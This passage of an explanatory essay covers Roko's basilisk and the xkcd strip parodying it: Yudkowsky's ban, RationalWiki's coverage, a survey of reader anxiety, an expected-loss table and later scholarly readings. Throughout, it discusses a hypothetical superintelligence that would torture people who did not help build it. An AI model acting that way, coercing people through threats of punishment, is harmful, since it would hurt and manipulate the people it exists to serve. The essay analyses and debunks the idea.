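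Yudkowsky explained in 2014 that he had never believed Roko's version of the argument. He was shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would get people tortured for knowing it, and had promptly put it on the public internet. Yudkowsky treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can harm those who learn it or others. He feared that some variant of the argument might work, and he thought nobody could benefit from reading about it, so even a small risk seemed enough reason to delete the post.

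His original comment partly supports this account. He wrote that he doubted anyone knew enough for the blackmail to work, but he also gave both the danger of blackmail and the nightmares as reasons for the ban. Readers who saw a furious comment followed by years of silence were unlikely to guess that he thought the argument was wrong.

The ban made the basilisk famous. It also removed commenters' long replies to Roko, which were the best help for anyone the idea had frightened. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, distressed LessWrong readers emailed that wiki's editors for help with an idea they couldn't discuss on LessWrong, and the editors wrote the article in response. The article became the main public source for several years, although its editors had misunderstood parts of the story. According to LessWrong's page, one editor had inferred from Yudkowsky's comments that LessWrong's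 members accepted the argument, and others thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's program when he was criticizing it.

The story had reached a much larger audience by the time Munroe drew the strip. On 17 July 2014, four months earlier, the online magazine Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" by David Auerbach. He wrote that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted the theories behind it, but that at least some LessWrong members accepted them.

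Some people probably took the basilisk seriously, but not many. Gwern, a LessWrong member, reported that only a few people there took it very seriously, and according to the site's page, critics had no evidence beyond the ban itself. A better indication comes from a 2016 survey in which LessWrong readers and former readers were asked whether they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 8.8% said yes, and 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not be representative, and people can feel anxious about an argument they don't believe.

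### What the joke does

Munroe's speaker keeps the form of Roko's threat but changes the demand. Roko's AI would punish people for not helping to create it, while the speaker's AI would punish them for not laughing at those who take Roko's AI seriously. By announcing this plan, the speaker laughs at them and so meets his own AI's demand. By Roko's logic, readers now know about the new AI and must laugh at them too to avoid punishment.

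Explain xkcd gives two readings of the title text. In the first, Munroe thinks that making fun of the basilisk is a more fitting duty than building it, and he answers it with an identical basilisk aimed at the opposite faction, which the site compares to mutually assured destruction. In the second, Munroe believes that some people really want to build Roko's AI. The site calls this a well-known misconception and traces it to a wiki article that wrongly suggested Yudkowsky was demanding money to build the AI, but notes that this history needs a citation.

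The phrase "working to bring about" gives the second reading some support because it sounds like an imitation of people building a basilisk. But the joke works just as well if its targets only worry about one, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Munroe believed. The first reading is more accurate, except that the two AIs don't really threaten opposing groups. A person could help build Roko's AI and also make fun of it, and would then be safe from both.

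The table below is an original illustration with invented numbers. Each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of existing and carrying out its threat, and its punishment is a loss of one million units, so ignoring its demand has an expected loss of one unit. The last column replaces the speaker's AI with one that punishes people for helping Roko's AI.

| What the person does | Expected loss from Roko's AI | Expected loss from the speaker's AI | Total | Total if the second AI punishes helpers instead |
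|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps nor mocks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Helps only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mocks only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helps and mocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The speaker's AI does not cancel the threat from Roko's, because helping still reduces a person's expected loss by 1, whether or not they also mock. Someone who took both threats seriously would therefore have reason to both help and mock. An AI that punished helpers would cancel Roko's threat, because everyone would then face the same expected loss and nobody would have a reason to help. A reader on explain xkcd made a similar proposal in 2025, promising to copy the basilisk and have the copy torture everyone the original had spared.

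Still, the title text can make Roko's threat look silly without canceling it. If Munroe can invent an AI with any demand he likes, it is unclear why anyone should obey the one Roko invented. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by believing. They object that the wager allows for only one god, when another might punish people who believe for selfish reasons. Yudkowsky had noted in the original 2010 discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI, and Roko accepted this objection in 2020.

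In the LessWrong thread about the strip, a commenter called AmagicalFishy imagined a future AI that gave eternal bliss to everyone who had *not* helped to create Roko's basilisk, and asked why anyone should worry about the basilisk more than about this AI or any of the endless others people could imagine. RowanE replied that people do know something about future AI, because humans will build it, and that a benevolent AI would have a reason to want to exist sooner, since it could save more lives. RowanE accepted that there is a lot of uncertainty, but not enough to assume that an AI that wants one thing is always as likely as an AI that wants the opposite.

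RowanE is right that the probabilities need not be equal. If Roko's AI were twice as likely as the one that punishes helpers, people who didn't help would face twice the expected loss of those who did, and the threats would no longer cancel. But this assumes that Roko's AI would carry out its threat, and wanting to exist sooner gives it no reason to torture people once it exists. RowanE didn't think anyone should obey it either, and recommended refusing to negotiate, which is much easier with a blackmailer who is "literally only imaginary".

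### How readers reacted

The LessWrong thread had 234 comments, and much of it was about the basilisk rather than the AI box. One regular xkcd reader was annoyed that many people would now first hear of the AI-box experiment alongside an unimportant, speculative idea that they were supposed to mock, and added that the strip wasn't funny enough to excuse this. Another thought it was funny and about as good as a normal xkcd. A third agreed that it was no worse than usual, but didn't find xkcd funny. Someone else complained that Munroe had sent thousands of people to look up the basilisk. Others saw a missed opportunity, because Munroe had shown the dangers of superintelligence to a huge audience but people were arguing about an old forum post.

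Yudkowsky responded at length on Reddit's xkcd forum, mostly by attacking RationalWiki, which neither the strip nor anyone there had mentioned. He accused its editors of malice or willful ignorance for writing that timeless decision theory treats punishing a simulated copy as punishing the original person. The theory takes no position on this. TobyBartels, a LessWrong commenter, agreed that this was an error but saw no clear sign of malice, since Roko had discussed that idea and the editors might have thought he endorsed it. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had stopped them from learning about it on LessWrong.

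A moderator removed Yudkowsky's comment under the forum's "Be nice" rule, told him he had no reason to pursue a personal vendetta there, and deleted most of the replies. An edited version of the comment later went back up, along with much of the discussion.

Many people on LessWrong thought he should have laughed it off. One popular comment drafted a cheerful reply for him, admitting that he had overreacted and that everyone else had overreacted to his overreaction. Another suggested that his institute sell plush basilisks to raise money, and someone replied that it would be more appropriate to give one to everybody who didn't donate. A few people disagreed, including one who argued that he should state the facts and ignore the damage to his reputation, and another who doubted that any response would satisfy his critics.

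Yudkowsky joked in the thread that the one thing people could deduce about future superintelligences was that they would condemn anyone who discussed the basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about it. He was leaving the thread up, he said, because he felt too lethargic to delete it. He would allow whatever the xkcd forum allowed, but said people should otherwise discuss the basilisk elsewhere.

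Humor might have made Yudkowsky look better, but it would not have explained Roko's argument. Commenters also asked for a calm, plain page that people could link to. One noted that a search for LessWrong and the basilisk returned RationalWiki first and nothing from Yudkowsky on the first page. LessWrong published such a page in October 2015 and made clear that the ban was over.

### The basilisk as religion

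The anthropologist Beth Singler used the episode to study how people who reject religion can end up repeating its arguments. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in the journal *Implicit Religion* in 2018, examines what Roko's argument owes to older religious ones and cites a comment by Yudkowsky from the xkcd thread. Implicit religion means commitments that take a religious form outside any recognized religion. Singler finds it significant that the basilisk came from people who prize rationality and openly deride religion. In an earlier abstract, *Don't Read This Post* (2016), she said she would look at how such communities draw a line between the religious and the secular, and would not debate whether the argument was valid.

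The resemblance is easy to see, since Roko's AI judges the dead and punishes those who knew of it and gave too little. But people can discuss a religion-like idea without believing it, and most LessWrong members rejected this one. That is a bigger problem for Kwiatkowski's later conference paper, *Punished by the Future* (2026), which calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology" and argues that it shows online communities ritually surrendering human agency to an algorithm. This may describe the few who were badly frightened. It fits less well with a community in which the best-known reaction was to delete Roko's post and four in five survey respondents had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk.
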